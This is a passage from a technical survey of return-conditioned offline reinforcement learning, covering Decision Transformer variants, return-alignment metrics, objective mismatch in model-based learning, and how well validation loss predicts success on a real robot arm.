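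In the three-state example, the move from $s_0$ to $s_2$ now has the label $0 + \max(0, 1) = 1$, so a target of 1 selects it. This corrects the first choice, but Decision Transformer also conditions on the history, and the data still contain no episode that went from $s_0$ to $s_2$ and then took the good action. It therefore has to generalize from the episodes that started at $s_1$.

Yamagata and colleagues first tested their method on a grid of 36 squares, using episodes of random movement after removing one that was nearly optimal. Decision Transformer averaged 15.9 points, CQL 40.0 and their method 42.2. The table gives normalized scores for Maze2D with a reward only at the goal. The last column is for a later correction of the labels.

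| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | With relabeled returns | With relabeled, discounted returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

Relabeling helped in all three mazes, but at first CQL still scored much higher. One reason is that CQL discounts future rewards, usually by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for only 37 percent of its value. Decision Transformer's returns-to-go include that reward in full. The critic's estimates are therefore often lower than the recorded returns, even when it has learned a better route, and the labels stay unchanged. Discounting the returns-to-go as well brought the scores to about CQL's level. However, the large maze needed a different discount factor, and Yamagata and colleagues assumed that such settings could be tuned with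 access to the environment, which a user with only recorded data would not have.

In a more direct test of stitching, Yamagata and colleagues removed a growing share of the best episodes from Hopper's medium-replay data and compared each method with the best episode that remained. Decision Transformer never outperformed that episode with the original returns, but with relabeled returns it did once the best 40 or 50 percent of the episodes were removed.

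On the original robot data, which include fairly good episodes, relabeling did not help. Across six datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 55.6 without it and 53.6 with it, while CQL, which lets the critic choose the actions, averaged 70.7. Yamagata and colleagues argue that using the critic to relabel data instead is more robust. With all the reward at the end of the episode, CQL scored below 10 on most of the robot datasets, but the model trained on its labels averaged 43.0, compared with 50.8 for the ordinary Decision Transformer. Nearly half of that gap came from Walker's medium-replay data, where the critic overestimated many returns and the relabeled model scored 29.6, compared with 51.6 for the ordinary one.

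The final stage of this method is still supervised learning, but the labels are now estimates rather than facts about the recordings. The user has to train and tune a critic, and its errors become part of the training data. A low prediction loss does not rule out these errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as part of a wider pattern in which later variants of Decision Transformer put back pieces of reinforcement learning that the original left out.

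### Varying the length of the history

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) leaves the recorded returns unchanged and shortens the history when a longer one would lead the model to continue a poor episode. Suppose a good and a bad episode pass through the same state. If the model receives the bad episode's earlier steps, it can distinguish the two episodes and will continue the bad one, but if it receives only the current state, both continuations are possible.

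The model also learns to estimate the highest return that followed a given stretch of history in the data, using expectile regression at level 0.99. Before each action, the program tries histories of 1, 3, 5 and more steps and keeps the one with the highest estimate. It then samples a return input from the model's predicted returns, strongly favoring high ones, and the model predicts the action.

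In the three-state example, the history from $s_0$ to $s_2$ always ended with a return of 0, while a history containing only $s_2$ could be followed by a return of 1. The program would therefore drop the earlier step, and the model would take the good action. Shortening the history doesn't help with the first choice, because every recorded return from $s_0$ is 0. The agent would still reach $s_2$ only half the time and earn 0.5 on average.

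Wu and colleagues tested the method on recordings of walking robots. These are average scores for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker:

| Data | Decision Transformer | Elastic Decision Transformer | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 58.4 | 59.6 | 63.6 |
| Medium-replay | 46.7 | 67.2 | 69.9 |

Nearly all the improvement is on the medium-replay data, which mix episodes of very different quality. But the Decision Transformer score of 46.7 is low, since Chen and colleagues reported 62.0 on the same three tasks. Compared with their result, the gain is about 5 points instead of 20.

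A comparison of history lengths within Wu and colleagues' own model avoids this problem. The model's total score over eight datasets was 570.3 with a variable history and 507.6 with a fixed history of 20 steps. Decision Transformer's total on these datasets was 495.6, so most of the improvement over this baseline seems to come from varying the history, and little from the new way of choosing returns. A short history is not better in itself, because a fixed length of 5 steps gave only 483.9.

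It is less clear that stitching explains the improvement. The model used short histories more often on the medium data, where it gained almost nothing, than on the medium-replay data. Wu and colleagues suggest that episodes in the medium data often pass through similar states but are too alike for switching between them to help much, while the medium-replay data offers fewer but more valuable chances to switch. That is plausible, but they tested the model on walking robots and Atari games, not on mazes that require stitching.

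Elastic Decision Transformer had a clearer advantage when a single network controlled four robots, with medium-replay data for each. Its total score was 276.4, compared with 235.1 for IQL and 191.3 for Decision Transformer. With a separate network for each robot, IQL was slightly ahead, scoring 301.0 to Elastic Decision Transformer's 293.6.

Elastic Decision Transformer stays closer to ordinary supervised learning than relabeling does, because all its training labels come directly from the recordings. Most of its additional computation happens at test time. With a maximum history of 20 steps, it has to compare ten histories before every action, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge may be too slow for real-time control. Its return estimates also cover only what happened within single episodes. If reaching the goal requires parts of three episodes, the highest return recorded from the start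 does not reflect that route, whereas a critic can pass the value of the goal back through all three.

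## Asking for a specific return: does the model deliver what was requested?

A benchmark score measures how much reward a return-conditioned model can collect, but not whether the target return controls that amount. *Return alignment* is how closely the achieved return follows the target across a range of targets, and methods rank quite differently on it than on benchmark scores.

Yang and Zhang measured return alignment for six methods on the nine standard D4RL robot datasets. One is Decision Transformer, and another, Decision ConvFormer, replaces its attention with convolution. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, proposed a third (RADT), which gives the return its own path into the network. QT and QCS add a critic and train the policy partly to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Q-ALIGN DT is Yang and Zhang's own method. The table compares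 the usual benchmark score with the alignment error, where lower is better:

| Method | Average score with a high target | Average alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| RADT | 82.0 | 18.6 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 82.2 | 17.9 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

Among the five earlier methods, QT and QCS have the highest scores and the largest alignment errors. Decision Transformer has the lowest score, but its error is about a third smaller than theirs. The earlier methods' scores come mostly from their original papers, while Yang and Zhang retrained the models to measure alignment. On Walker's medium-expert data, QT's error was 63.7, roughly the error of a model that scored 107 whatever return the user requested.

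### From a curve to a single error

To measure return alignment, researchers give a trained model a target return, run several episodes and average the returns it achieves. They repeat this for other targets and plot achieved return against target return. A perfectly aligned model produces a diagonal line, while a model that ignores the target produces a flat one.

Yang and Zhang tested targets 100 points apart, with 30 episodes for each. On HalfCheetah the targets ran from −280 to 12,135, which means about 125 targets and more than 3,700 episodes. They summarized each curve by its root mean squared error,

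$$M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\text{achieved}_j - \text{target}_j\big)^2},$$

with both quantities on the D4RL scale. Tanaka and colleagues used seven equally spaced targets, from the bottom 5 percent to the top 5 percent of the returns in each dataset. They averaged the absolute errors on a scale that sets the lowest target to 0 and the highest to 100.

The two kinds of error are not interchangeable, because squaring gives a few large misses more weight and the scales differ. A score of 100 means expert performance in one case and the best recorded returns in the other. Yang and Zhang also average the episodes before they compute the error, which can hide unreliable behavior. If half the episodes score 0 and half score 100, the average matches a target of 50 exactly, even though every episode missed it by 50.

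The range of targets makes the biggest difference. Yang and Zhang list one pair of limits per robot, the returns that D4RL scores as 0 and 100, although they describe the limits as the lowest and highest returns in each dataset. With these limits, a model trained on medium data is tested on requests for expert performance, which no episode in that data achieved.

### Two conflicting results on HalfCheetah

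Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they plotted. They wrote that Decision Transformer could "almost perfectly match" the requested returns on HalfCheetah, Walker and Pong. Yang and Zhang, however, found almost no response to the target on HalfCheetah.

The data are part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues' robot curves all come from medium-replay data, which contain a wide spread of returns, while Yang and Zhang also tested medium and medium-expert data. Tanaka and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' released code on all three kinds and found an average error of 7.2 on medium-replay, 17.0 on medium-expert and 36.9 on medium. A model that ignored the target would have an error of at least 28.6 on this scale, because no single return is close to all seven targets. The 2021 result therefore holds up on medium-replay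 data, but on medium data the model does no better than one that ignores the target.

The target range matters as well. With targets spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always scores $c$ has a root mean squared error of

$$\sqrt{(c-50)^2 + \tfrac{100^2}{12}}.$$

At the end of training, Yang and Zhang's Decision Transformer scored 42.2 on HalfCheetah's medium data and 38.9 on medium-replay. The table compares its measured alignment errors with those of two hypothetical models. On each dataset, the first model gets the Decision Transformer's score at every target, while the second matches every target up to that score and gets the same score for all higher targets.

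| HalfCheetah data | Measured error | Same score at every target | Perfect match up to that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 29.2 | 29.9 | 25.4 |
| Medium-replay | 30.9 | 30.9 | 27.6 |

The measured errors fit a flat curve well, but the two imaginary models differ by less than 5 points because more than half of the targets are out of reach for both. A model that matched every target up to 38.9 and averaged 34 at higher ones would also have an error of about 30.9 on medium-replay data. This pattern is plausible, since Chen and colleagues found that HalfCheetah did better with a target of half the expert return than with a higher one.

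Differences in data and target range can explain why one group reported a close match and the other a large error. They can't explain a flat curve at low targets on medium-replay data, which contains many suitable episodes. If Yang and Zhang's description applies there too, it contradicts both earlier results. The number of episodes averaged is an unlikely cause, because averaging more episodes reduces noise but doesn't flatten a slope. All three groups used the official Decision Transformer code, but they may have trained it for different lengths of time or with different settings.

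Decision Transformer's error on the medium-expert data was 19.8. A model that always scored 92, close to Decision Transformer's final score on this data, would have an error of about 51, so the target clearly had some effect. But a model that used a medium policy scoring 42 for targets below 67 and an expert policy scoring 92 for targets above it would have an error of about 19. Decision Transformer may therefore have learned to choose between the two recorded policies without learning to run at the speeds between them.

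### Why the loss allows a model to ignore the target

The training loss penalizes a model for ignoring the return only to the extent that the return helps predict the next action. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the penalty is the mutual information between the action and the return, given the state and history. The penalty is zero when the state and history already determine the action.

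Suppose half of the recorded episodes show a robot running slowly, with a return of 50, and the other half show it running fast, with a return of 100. At the first step, only the return distinguishes the two gaits, so a model that ignores it has a loss $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats higher. From the second step on, the earlier actions reveal the gait and the return adds no information. Over an episode of 200 steps, ignoring the return therefore raises the average loss by only 0.0035 nats. In a test, however, the model starts with a random gait and continues it, so half of the requests for a return of 100 produce a return of 50.

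The loss also doesn't determine what a model should do after starting with the wrong gait, since no recorded episode changes from slow to fast running.

On medium data, where one policy produced all the episodes, even a perfectly trained model would respond only weakly to the target return. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the poor alignment on HalfCheetah's medium data to its narrow distribution of returns. The episodes contain hardly any examples of a slow gait, so a better network could not learn one from them.

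### Giving the return its own path

Tanaka and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on recordings of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. To look for a cause inside the network, they examined the first attention layer, which combines information from different tokens using weights that add up to one. At the token that predicts the action, nearly all the weight went to states and actions and very little to returns. Consistent with this, the return-to-go fell in an almost straight line to far below zero for every target, which means the robot kept earning reward at the same rate after it had reached the requested total.

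RADT separates the returns from the states and actions. Ordinary attention processes the states and actions first, and two additional components then bring in the returns:

- **Sequence Return Aligner.** A second attention layer combines only return tokens. Its weights also add up to one, so none of the weight can go to states or actions.
- **Stepwise Return Aligner.** The network rescales and shifts each state or action token by amounts it computes from the return-to-go at the same step.

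For a state token $s$ with return-to-go $R$, the second component computes

$$s' = \big(1+\gamma(R)\big)\odot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(s) + \beta(R),$$

where LayerNorm brings the token's values to a common scale, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and small networks produce $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The training loss is the same as before. RADT only makes it harder for the network to reach a low loss without using the return.

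Across 12 robot datasets, the average error fell from 19.5 for Decision Transformer to 10.8 for RADT. It fell from 23.2 to 3.5 on Ant's medium-replay data, but only from 36.9 to 36.3 on HalfCheetah's medium data, as one would expect if those data lack the necessary variety. Removing the stepwise component generally did more harm than removing the sequence component, so connecting each state directly to its current return seems to be the more useful change. Low attention weights can't fully explain the errors, since Decision Transformer aligned well on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data.

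RADT also reduced the errors on four Atari games, but these errors are harder to interpret because the dataset's clipped rewards and the games' points are in different units. Decision Transformer's error on Qbert was 184, almost twice the full range of targets.

Yang and Zhang's tests show a weakness of RADT. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, where Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 1.8, Yang and Zhang measured 50.2, compared with 30.9 for Decision Transformer. The scales differ, but that can't explain the reversal. One possible explanation is that RADT follows targets within the range of its training data but misses targets far above that range because it relies more on the target. On the other eight datasets, RADT's average error was 14.4, compared with 20.2 for Decision Transformer.

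### Simpler networks without return tokens

Two designs from 2026 also take the return out of the token sequence, mainly to improve scores and save computation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that successive returns-to-go differ by the reward the agent just received. Under standard assumptions, past rewards add no information about the current situation beyond what the observations and actions provide, so only the latest return-to-go should matter.

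The Decoupled Decision Transformer processes only observations and actions, then uses the latest return-to-go to rescale and shift the output before predicting the action. This is similar to RADT's stepwise component, but it acts only once, after the transformer. Leaving returns out of the input makes the sequence a third shorter. With the loss unchanged, the average score on the nine robot datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6, and Hopper's medium data contributed almost half of the gain.

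When the same group kept the original network but hid all but the latest return-to-go, the average rose by only 0.3 points, to 75.3. Redundant returns therefore do not seem to have been the main problem, and most of the improvement must come from how the latest return enters the network.

In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this under the name SlimDT. On the walking robots, the best version used the same arrangement as the Decoupled Decision Transformer and had the same scores. On six datasets of a simulated hand handling objects, combining the return with the state before the transformer worked better. Using the best version for each dataset, SlimDT averaged 53.1, compared with 32.2 for Decision Transformer. The best single version averaged 48.3. Rewards in these tasks can jump after a small change in the state. The researchers suspect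 that the history of returns helps the model detect such events, so past returns may not always be redundant.

Neither paper measures return alignment. SlimDT's target for Hopper was 7,200, more than twice an expert's return, and a good score at that target does not show what return the model achieves when the user requests 1,500. Both designs resemble the more useful part of RADT, so they may also improve alignment, but confirming this would require plotting achieved return against target return.

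### Checking actions against the target

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Double Check My Desired Return*, combine a return-conditioned model with a critic and use the critic mainly at test time. Their method, Doctor, trains a transformer to fill in hidden parts of recorded episodes, while the critic learns to estimate the best return that can follow each action. Before each action, the program does the following:

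1. It draws 300 returns close to the target, within 5 percent of the highest return in the data.
2. The model proposes an action for each of these returns, and the critic estimates its value.
3. The program picks the action whose estimated value is closest to the target.

If the target is 50 and three proposed actions have estimated values of 44, 49 and 58, the agent takes the second because its value is closest to the target. If the target is higher than every estimate, the closest value is also the highest, so the same rule maximizes reward. After each reward $r$, the target $R$ becomes $(R-r)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the critic's discount factor.

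Pei and colleagues measured average absolute errors on three medium datasets, with and without this check:

| Robot | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 26.2 | 16.2 |
| Hopper | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Walker | 28.6 | 12.0 |

The difference on Hopper is within the variation between seeds, but the other two differences are larger. In another test on Hopper, alignment improved as the number of sampled returns rose from 2 to 300. The check adds little time because the network evaluates all the candidates at once. Doctor also had a higher total score than Decision Transformer on the nine robot datasets (769.7 against 676.8).

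In a maze demonstration, the agent came close to the highest target return but overshot the two lower ones. With targets of 10, 40 and 80, it achieved 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. It may have been unable to score as low as 10, because the reward in this maze depends on the distance to the goal and is positive even when the agent stands still.

The critic estimates the best possible future, so an agent can delay earning reward even when its total return exactly matches the request. For example, say an agent can earn 0 or 1 at each of ten steps, and a user requests a total of 5. At the first step, earning 1 leaves a best possible total of 10, and earning 0 leaves 9. Since 9 is closer to 5, an agent choosing freely between the two would earn 0. It would do the same for the next four steps, then earn 1 at each of the last five. Doctor limits this effect by considering only actions that the model proposes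 for returns near the target. But Yang and Zhang observed something similar in their own method, where the robot sometimes put off earning part of the requested return until later in the episode. A user who wants a steady half speed cannot specify that with the total return alone.

### Maximum value or the requested value

A critic can also ruin return alignment. QT, one of the two high-scoring methods with large alignment errors, minimizes the average of

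$$\|\pi(s,R) - a\|^2 - \eta\, Q\big(s, \pi(s,R)\big).$$

The first term pulls the policy's action toward the recorded action $a$. The second, weighted by $\eta$, rewards actions that the critic $Q$ rates highly, but it does not compare the critic's estimate with the requested return $R$.

For a single joint, suppose the critic's estimate rises by $q$ for each unit of additional force. If $\bar a(R)$ is the average recorded force for return $R$, the loss is lowest when the model applies a force of $\bar a(R) + \eta q/2$. The model therefore adds the same amount of force whether the user requests a return of 30 or 90. If that addition is large, the two requests can also produce nearly identical actions, because joints have a maximum force. Yang and Zhang describe this as a trade-off in which critic-based methods reach high scores but move toward high-return behavior regardless of the target.

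Q-ALIGN DT uses the critic to compare actions for different targets. During training, the program adds a random number $\delta$ to every return-to-go in the model's input and checks how the predicted action changes. If the target goes up, the critic should not rate the new action lower, and if the target goes down, it should not rate it higher. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{SL}} + \lambda \sum_i I_i\,\big|Q(s_i, \hat a_i^{\delta}) - Q(s_i, \hat a_i)\big|.$$

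$L_{\text{SL}}$ is the squared error on recorded actions and states. The model predicts action $\hat a_i$ with the original returns and $\hat a_i^{\delta}$ with the altered returns. $I_i$ is 1 if the critic's estimate moved in the opposite direction to the target and 0 otherwise. For example, if a higher target lowers the estimate from 50 to 47, the penalty is $3\lambda$, but if it raises the estimate to 52, there is no penalty. Training treats the estimate for the original action as fixed, so the penalty changes only the action for the altered target.

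The penalty depends only on the order of the estimates, so it is less sensitive to errors in the critic's scale. It is also weak, because a model that takes the same action at every target never incurs it. The imitation loss still has to connect particular returns to particular actions.

A version that kept rewarding larger gaps after the order was correct scored only 42.9 on Hopper's medium data, compared with 102.5 for the normal version, and 14.3 on Walker's, compared with 95.1. Pushing actions further than the data support seems harmful even when the direction is right.

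The critic also has to learn about behavior that is better than the average in the data, so Yang and Zhang train it on the actions the policy would take next if the target were higher. When they froze the critic after its initial training, the average alignment error rose from about 9 to 23. Most of the increase was at low targets, where the robot often fell within the first few steps.

To separate the effect of the loss from a small change they made to the network, Yang and Zhang tested each alone:

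| Version | Average alignment error |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 |
| With the network change | 19.3 |
| With the alignment penalty | 12.8 |
| With both | 9.1 |

Changing the loss clearly mattered more. But a lower error can also reflect a higher maximum return. On HalfCheetah's medium data, Q-ALIGN DT scored 65.3 with a high target and had an alignment error of 12.4. A model that matched every target up to 65.3 and stayed at 65.3 for higher targets would have an error of 11.8, while one limited to Decision Transformer's 42.2 could not get below 25.4. So most of the improvement on this dataset comes from running faster. On Walker's medium data, better control over the return explains more of the improvement. With its final score of 67.6, Decision Transformer could have had an error as low as 10.6, but its actual error was 30.7, compared with 6.3 for Q-ALIGN DT.

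Q-ALIGN DT shows that the trade-off can be avoided, since it has both the highest average score and the lowest average error. In theory, it chooses the action with the highest estimated value, as QT does, but only when the target is extremely high. Yang and Zhang prove this under the strong assumption that the data include every possible action. They also argue that the ordering rule leaves fewer possible policies, which tightens the finite-sample bound. The method still shows some tension between the two goals on HalfCheetah, where training the critic with a larger increase in the target generally raised the score but also slightly increased the alignment error.

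In a separate test, the simulated robot had to run at requested speeds between 0 and 3, with penalties for running too fast or too slowly. Q-ALIGN DT and Decision Transformer had learned only from ordinary HalfCheetah recordings, and the target return was the only control. Over 200 steps, Q-ALIGN DT lost 142 points and Decision Transformer lost 765, or nearly 4 per step, more than the entire range of requested speeds. Prompt-DT, which was trained on this task and given short expert demonstrations, lost only 39. Q-ALIGN DT needed some trials to find suitable targets for the slowest and fastest speeds, but it still lost only 159 points with 5 candidate targets for each instead of 40.

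Q-ALIGN DT depends on a critic that can rank actions. The correlation between the critic's estimates and the returns that followed was 0.94 on Hopper's medium data, but 0.26 on an AntMaze task that gives a reward only at the goal. On that AntMaze task, Q-ALIGN DT succeeded in 73.2 percent of attempts and QT in 83.7 percent.

### When each metric is the right one

The highest achieved return is the right metric when more reward is always better and the user always requests as much as possible. Someone who wants a robot to reach the end of a maze doesn't need the model to produce a low return when asked for one. For this purpose, QT's poor alignment is harmless, and its higher score is a good reason to prefer it to Decision Transformer.

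Return alignment matters when users want different returns. Tanaka and colleagues give the examples of game opponents for beginners and experts, simulations that need people of varied ability, and animated figures that can walk as well as run. A developer could train a separate model for each level, but one aligned model would be easier to adjust. For these uses, the test should cover the returns that users will request. Targets far above the returns in the data also measure how well the model can improve on its recordings, which is useful to know but separate from alignment.

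Pei and colleagues ran tests in EpiCare, a simulator of medical treatment where the highest return may not be the best choice. EpiCare rewards recovery and subtracts points for harmful side effects, symptoms and the cost of treatment. They requested 40 and 80 percent of the highest recorded return. Compared with behavior cloning, Doctor raised the average return by 22 percent and reduced harmful events by 52 percent with the lower target. With the higher target, it raised the return by 65 percent and reduced harmful events by 40 percent. Decision Transformer hardly responded to the change in target.

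A doctor with a frail patient might prefer the lower target because it led to fewer harmful events. But the target return does not specify how the model should get a lower return. A treatment could have a low return because it is cautious or because it doesn't work, and both would score equally well on a measure of return alignment.

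## Choosing a model by its validation loss: evidence from learned simulators and robot arms

Yang and Zhang needed more than 3,700 test episodes to measure one model's return alignment on HalfCheetah. That many episodes are easy to run in a simulator but not on a real robot, and nobody could run them with patients. A user with several trained models would prefer to choose among them using recorded data alone. In supervised learning, the usual way to do this is to compare *validation loss*, the model's prediction error on recorded episodes kept out of training. The user may be choosing between training runs, settings such as network size, or *checkpoints*, which are copies of one network saved at different points in training.

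Validation loss shows whether a model has memorized its training data, but it averages errors over recorded states, and some errors matter far more than others. For example, a robot may have to close its gripper at one particular step of a 1,000-step episode to pick up an object. A model that is off by 1 at that step and by 0.01 at the other 999 has an average absolute error of about 0.011. A second model that is off by 0.02 at every step has nearly twice the average error, yet it picks up the object and the first model doesn't.

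A model's mistakes also take it to states missing from the recordings, and the validation loss does not cover those states. The bound proved by Brandfonbrener and colleagues guarantees a good score as the excess loss approaches zero, but it does not determine which of two models with ordinary losses is better.

### Accurate simulators that control badly

Much of the evidence comes from *model-based* reinforcement learning. There, a network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. A planner then uses the network as a simulator, tries many sequences of actions in it and carries out the beginning of the best one. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the two stages have different goals:

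$$\text{training: } \max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad \text{control: } \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)\Big].$$

Here $s'_i$ is the state that followed action $a_i$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The training objective does not include the reward. Lambert and colleagues coined the term *objective mismatch* for optimizing one quantity in the hope that another will improve with it. Return-conditioned models need no planner, but they have the same kind of mismatch.

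To measure the mismatch, Lambert and colleagues collected 1,000 networks for cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 for HalfCheetah. They ran ten trials with each network and compared the average reward with the network's likelihood, which is high when its predictions are accurate. The table gives the correlations for three kinds of validation data, where 1 would mean that likelihood predicted reward perfectly.

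| Validation data | Cartpole | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert episodes | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Episodes collected during learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| States and actions from the entire range | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even a linear correlation of 0.59 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in reward unexplained. In cartpole, likelihood predicted reward better when the validation data came from states that a good controller visits. HalfCheetah does not fit this pattern, perhaps because the robot sometimes got into a position it could not recover from, which split the results on expert data into two groups.

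Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would also have produced a worse controller than stopping earlier. When Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole networks on data from the entire range, the reward peaked and then declined, while the validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 passes through the data.

Another test was designed to make a good network perform badly without lowering its likelihood. It started with a cartpole network that earned a reward of 176. A search program adjusted only the last layer, which holds about 1 percent of the parameters, to reduce the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood fell. The reward dropped to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same as before except for a spike at step 25.

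This proves that a network can combine high likelihood with poor control, but ordinary training does not search for such networks. Lambert and colleagues also found extremely different rewards among normally trained HalfCheetah networks with similar likelihoods, which is more relevant to a user. They compared the planned actions but found no clear reason for the difference.

Calculating the validation likelihood over consecutive steps of an episode, instead of steps drawn at random, slightly raised its correlation with reward. This may be because a single unusual step can dominate a small random batch.

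### Giving more weight to the states that matter

Lambert and colleagues also changed the training loss so that errors near an expert's path through the task counted more. They multiplied the loss at each data point by

$$\omega = c\,e^{-d^*},$$

where $d^*$ is the distance from that point to the nearest point on the expert's path and $c$ is a constant. Points on the path get a weight of 1, and points at the edge of the range get almost none.

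They varied the amount of data and how far it extended from the expert's path. For each combination, they drew five datasets and trained five networks on each, according to the project page, *mbrl mismatch*. With fewer than 1,000 data points, reweighting produced moderately good controllers from much less data than ordinary training needed. With more data, the results became more variable. Networks trained only on points very close to the expert's path did poorly, because the planner's random search takes the cart off the path and the network has to make predictions there too.

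The obvious drawback is that this remedy requires an expert's path, and a user who has one may not need a planner. Weighting each point by its reward would avoid this, but Lambert and colleagues expect it to work badly when the reward depends on the distance to a target. The network would become accurate near the target and neglect the route to it. (Rebalancing by return, which Bai and colleagues used for Decision Transformer, doesn't have this problem, because every step of a good episode gets the same weight.)

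Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why accurate prediction had seemed to be enough. A known theorem limits the difference between the return a policy earns in the simulator and the return it earns in reality:

$$\big|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\big| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\Big).$$

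$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ limits the simulator's average error on the behavior policy's data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ limits how far the new policy departs from the behavior policy. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, no return exceeds 100, but the fraction in front is about 14,000. Keeping the simulator's part of the bound below 1 would require an error below about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ nats. The other part grows as the new policy moves away from the behavior policy, which it must do to improve.

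Wei and colleagues found 85 papers on objective mismatch and sorted the 46 that offered a solution into four families. The most common is *value equivalence*, which trains the simulator to give the same estimates of future reward as the real environment. Such a simulator can ignore details that don't affect reward. Another family, *differentiable planning*, uses a planner built so that training can trace the reward back through it and adjust the simulator directly. Lambert and colleagues had noted that this solves the problem in theory but is hard to scale to complex systems.

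*Distribution correction* keeps the simulator and reweights its episodes. If the simulator makes an event twice as likely as it really is, episodes with that event count half as much. An episode's weight is the product of the weights at each step, so a 1 percent error in the same direction at each of 1,000 steps changes it by a factor of about 21,000. *Control as inference* treats learning the simulator and improving the policy as parts of a single probability problem and derives both training objectives from it.

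These methods change how people train a model, but they don't solve the problem of choosing which of several trained models to put on a robot.

### A robot arm that never starts

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares validation results with 930 trials on a real robot arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball placed among two red ones and drop it in a basket within 30 seconds. A person recorded 225 demonstrations by remote control. Cowling kept 25 for validation and trained models on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the rest.

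All four policies learn by imitation and have no return input. ACT predicts a short sequence of actions directly. Diffusion Policy begins with random noise and removes it step by step to produce actions. SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ use a related technique called *flow matching* and start from pretrained networks. Cowling trained Diffusion Policy on two versions of the data, with and without the idle pause before the person's first movement.

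The four policies have different loss functions, so Cowling also measured *action error*, the average absolute difference between a policy's actions and those in the validation demonstrations. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' action error and their success on the robot. A value of −1 would mean that a lower error always went with more successes.

| Policy | All models | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Models with the same demonstrations |
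|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, pause removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, pause included | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

ACT's strong correlation of −0.88 may reflect the number of demonstrations, since models trained on more of them had both lower errors and more successes. Ranking the ACT models by number of demonstrations, without any validation, would have predicted success equally well. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, the correlations were indistinguishable from zero.

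That part of the test was weak because most models had only ten trials, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in the success rate, and because ACT's seeds may have been about equally good. SmolVLA's seeds did seem to differ. With 200 demonstrations, its four seeds moved the arm from its starting position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, but their action errors differed by only about 1 percent.

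Comparing different policies gave a worse result. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success across the five rows of the table was +0.90, so policies with lower errors generally did worse on the robot. Diffusion Policy with the pause included had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. Some of this comes from how Cowling measured error. Predictions get harder further into the future, and the measure covered 24 steps for Diffusion Policy but 100 for ACT. Five policies are also very few for estimating a correlation.

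The errors of SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ can be compared fairly because both were measured over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, the errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of trials and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73 percent. Nearly all of the difference came from trials in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. In trials where the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded 71 percent of the time and $\pi_{0.5}$ 73 percent.

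This failure ended 47 percent of all SmolVLA trials and 96 percent of trials for Diffusion Policy trained on data that included the pause. Validation on demonstrations can't detect it, because the person always moved the arm eventually. During the pause, the correct prediction is to stay still, so a policy that never starts gets a low error on those frames. Removing the pause from the data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70. Its validation results got slightly worse, but the two versions were validated on different frames, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

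Lighting also affected the results, since the room was dimmer during the trials than during the recordings. In brighter light, the same Diffusion Policy models started in 16 of 50 trials instead of 2 of 50. Validation data recorded under the training conditions would not reveal a problem with dim light either.

For SmolVLA, action error correlated with success at −0.81 among trials where the arm moved. Cowling concludes that validation is informative once the arm starts. But this correlation also covers models trained on different numbers of demonstrations, so it may again reflect the amount of data. It does not show that action error could be used to pick the best of several seeds.

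The loss on the training demonstrations was even less useful, since it ranked the models in reverse order of success. ACT models trained on 12 demonstrations could fit them almost perfectly but succeeded in only 1 of 40 trials.

### When the loss rises and the actions improve

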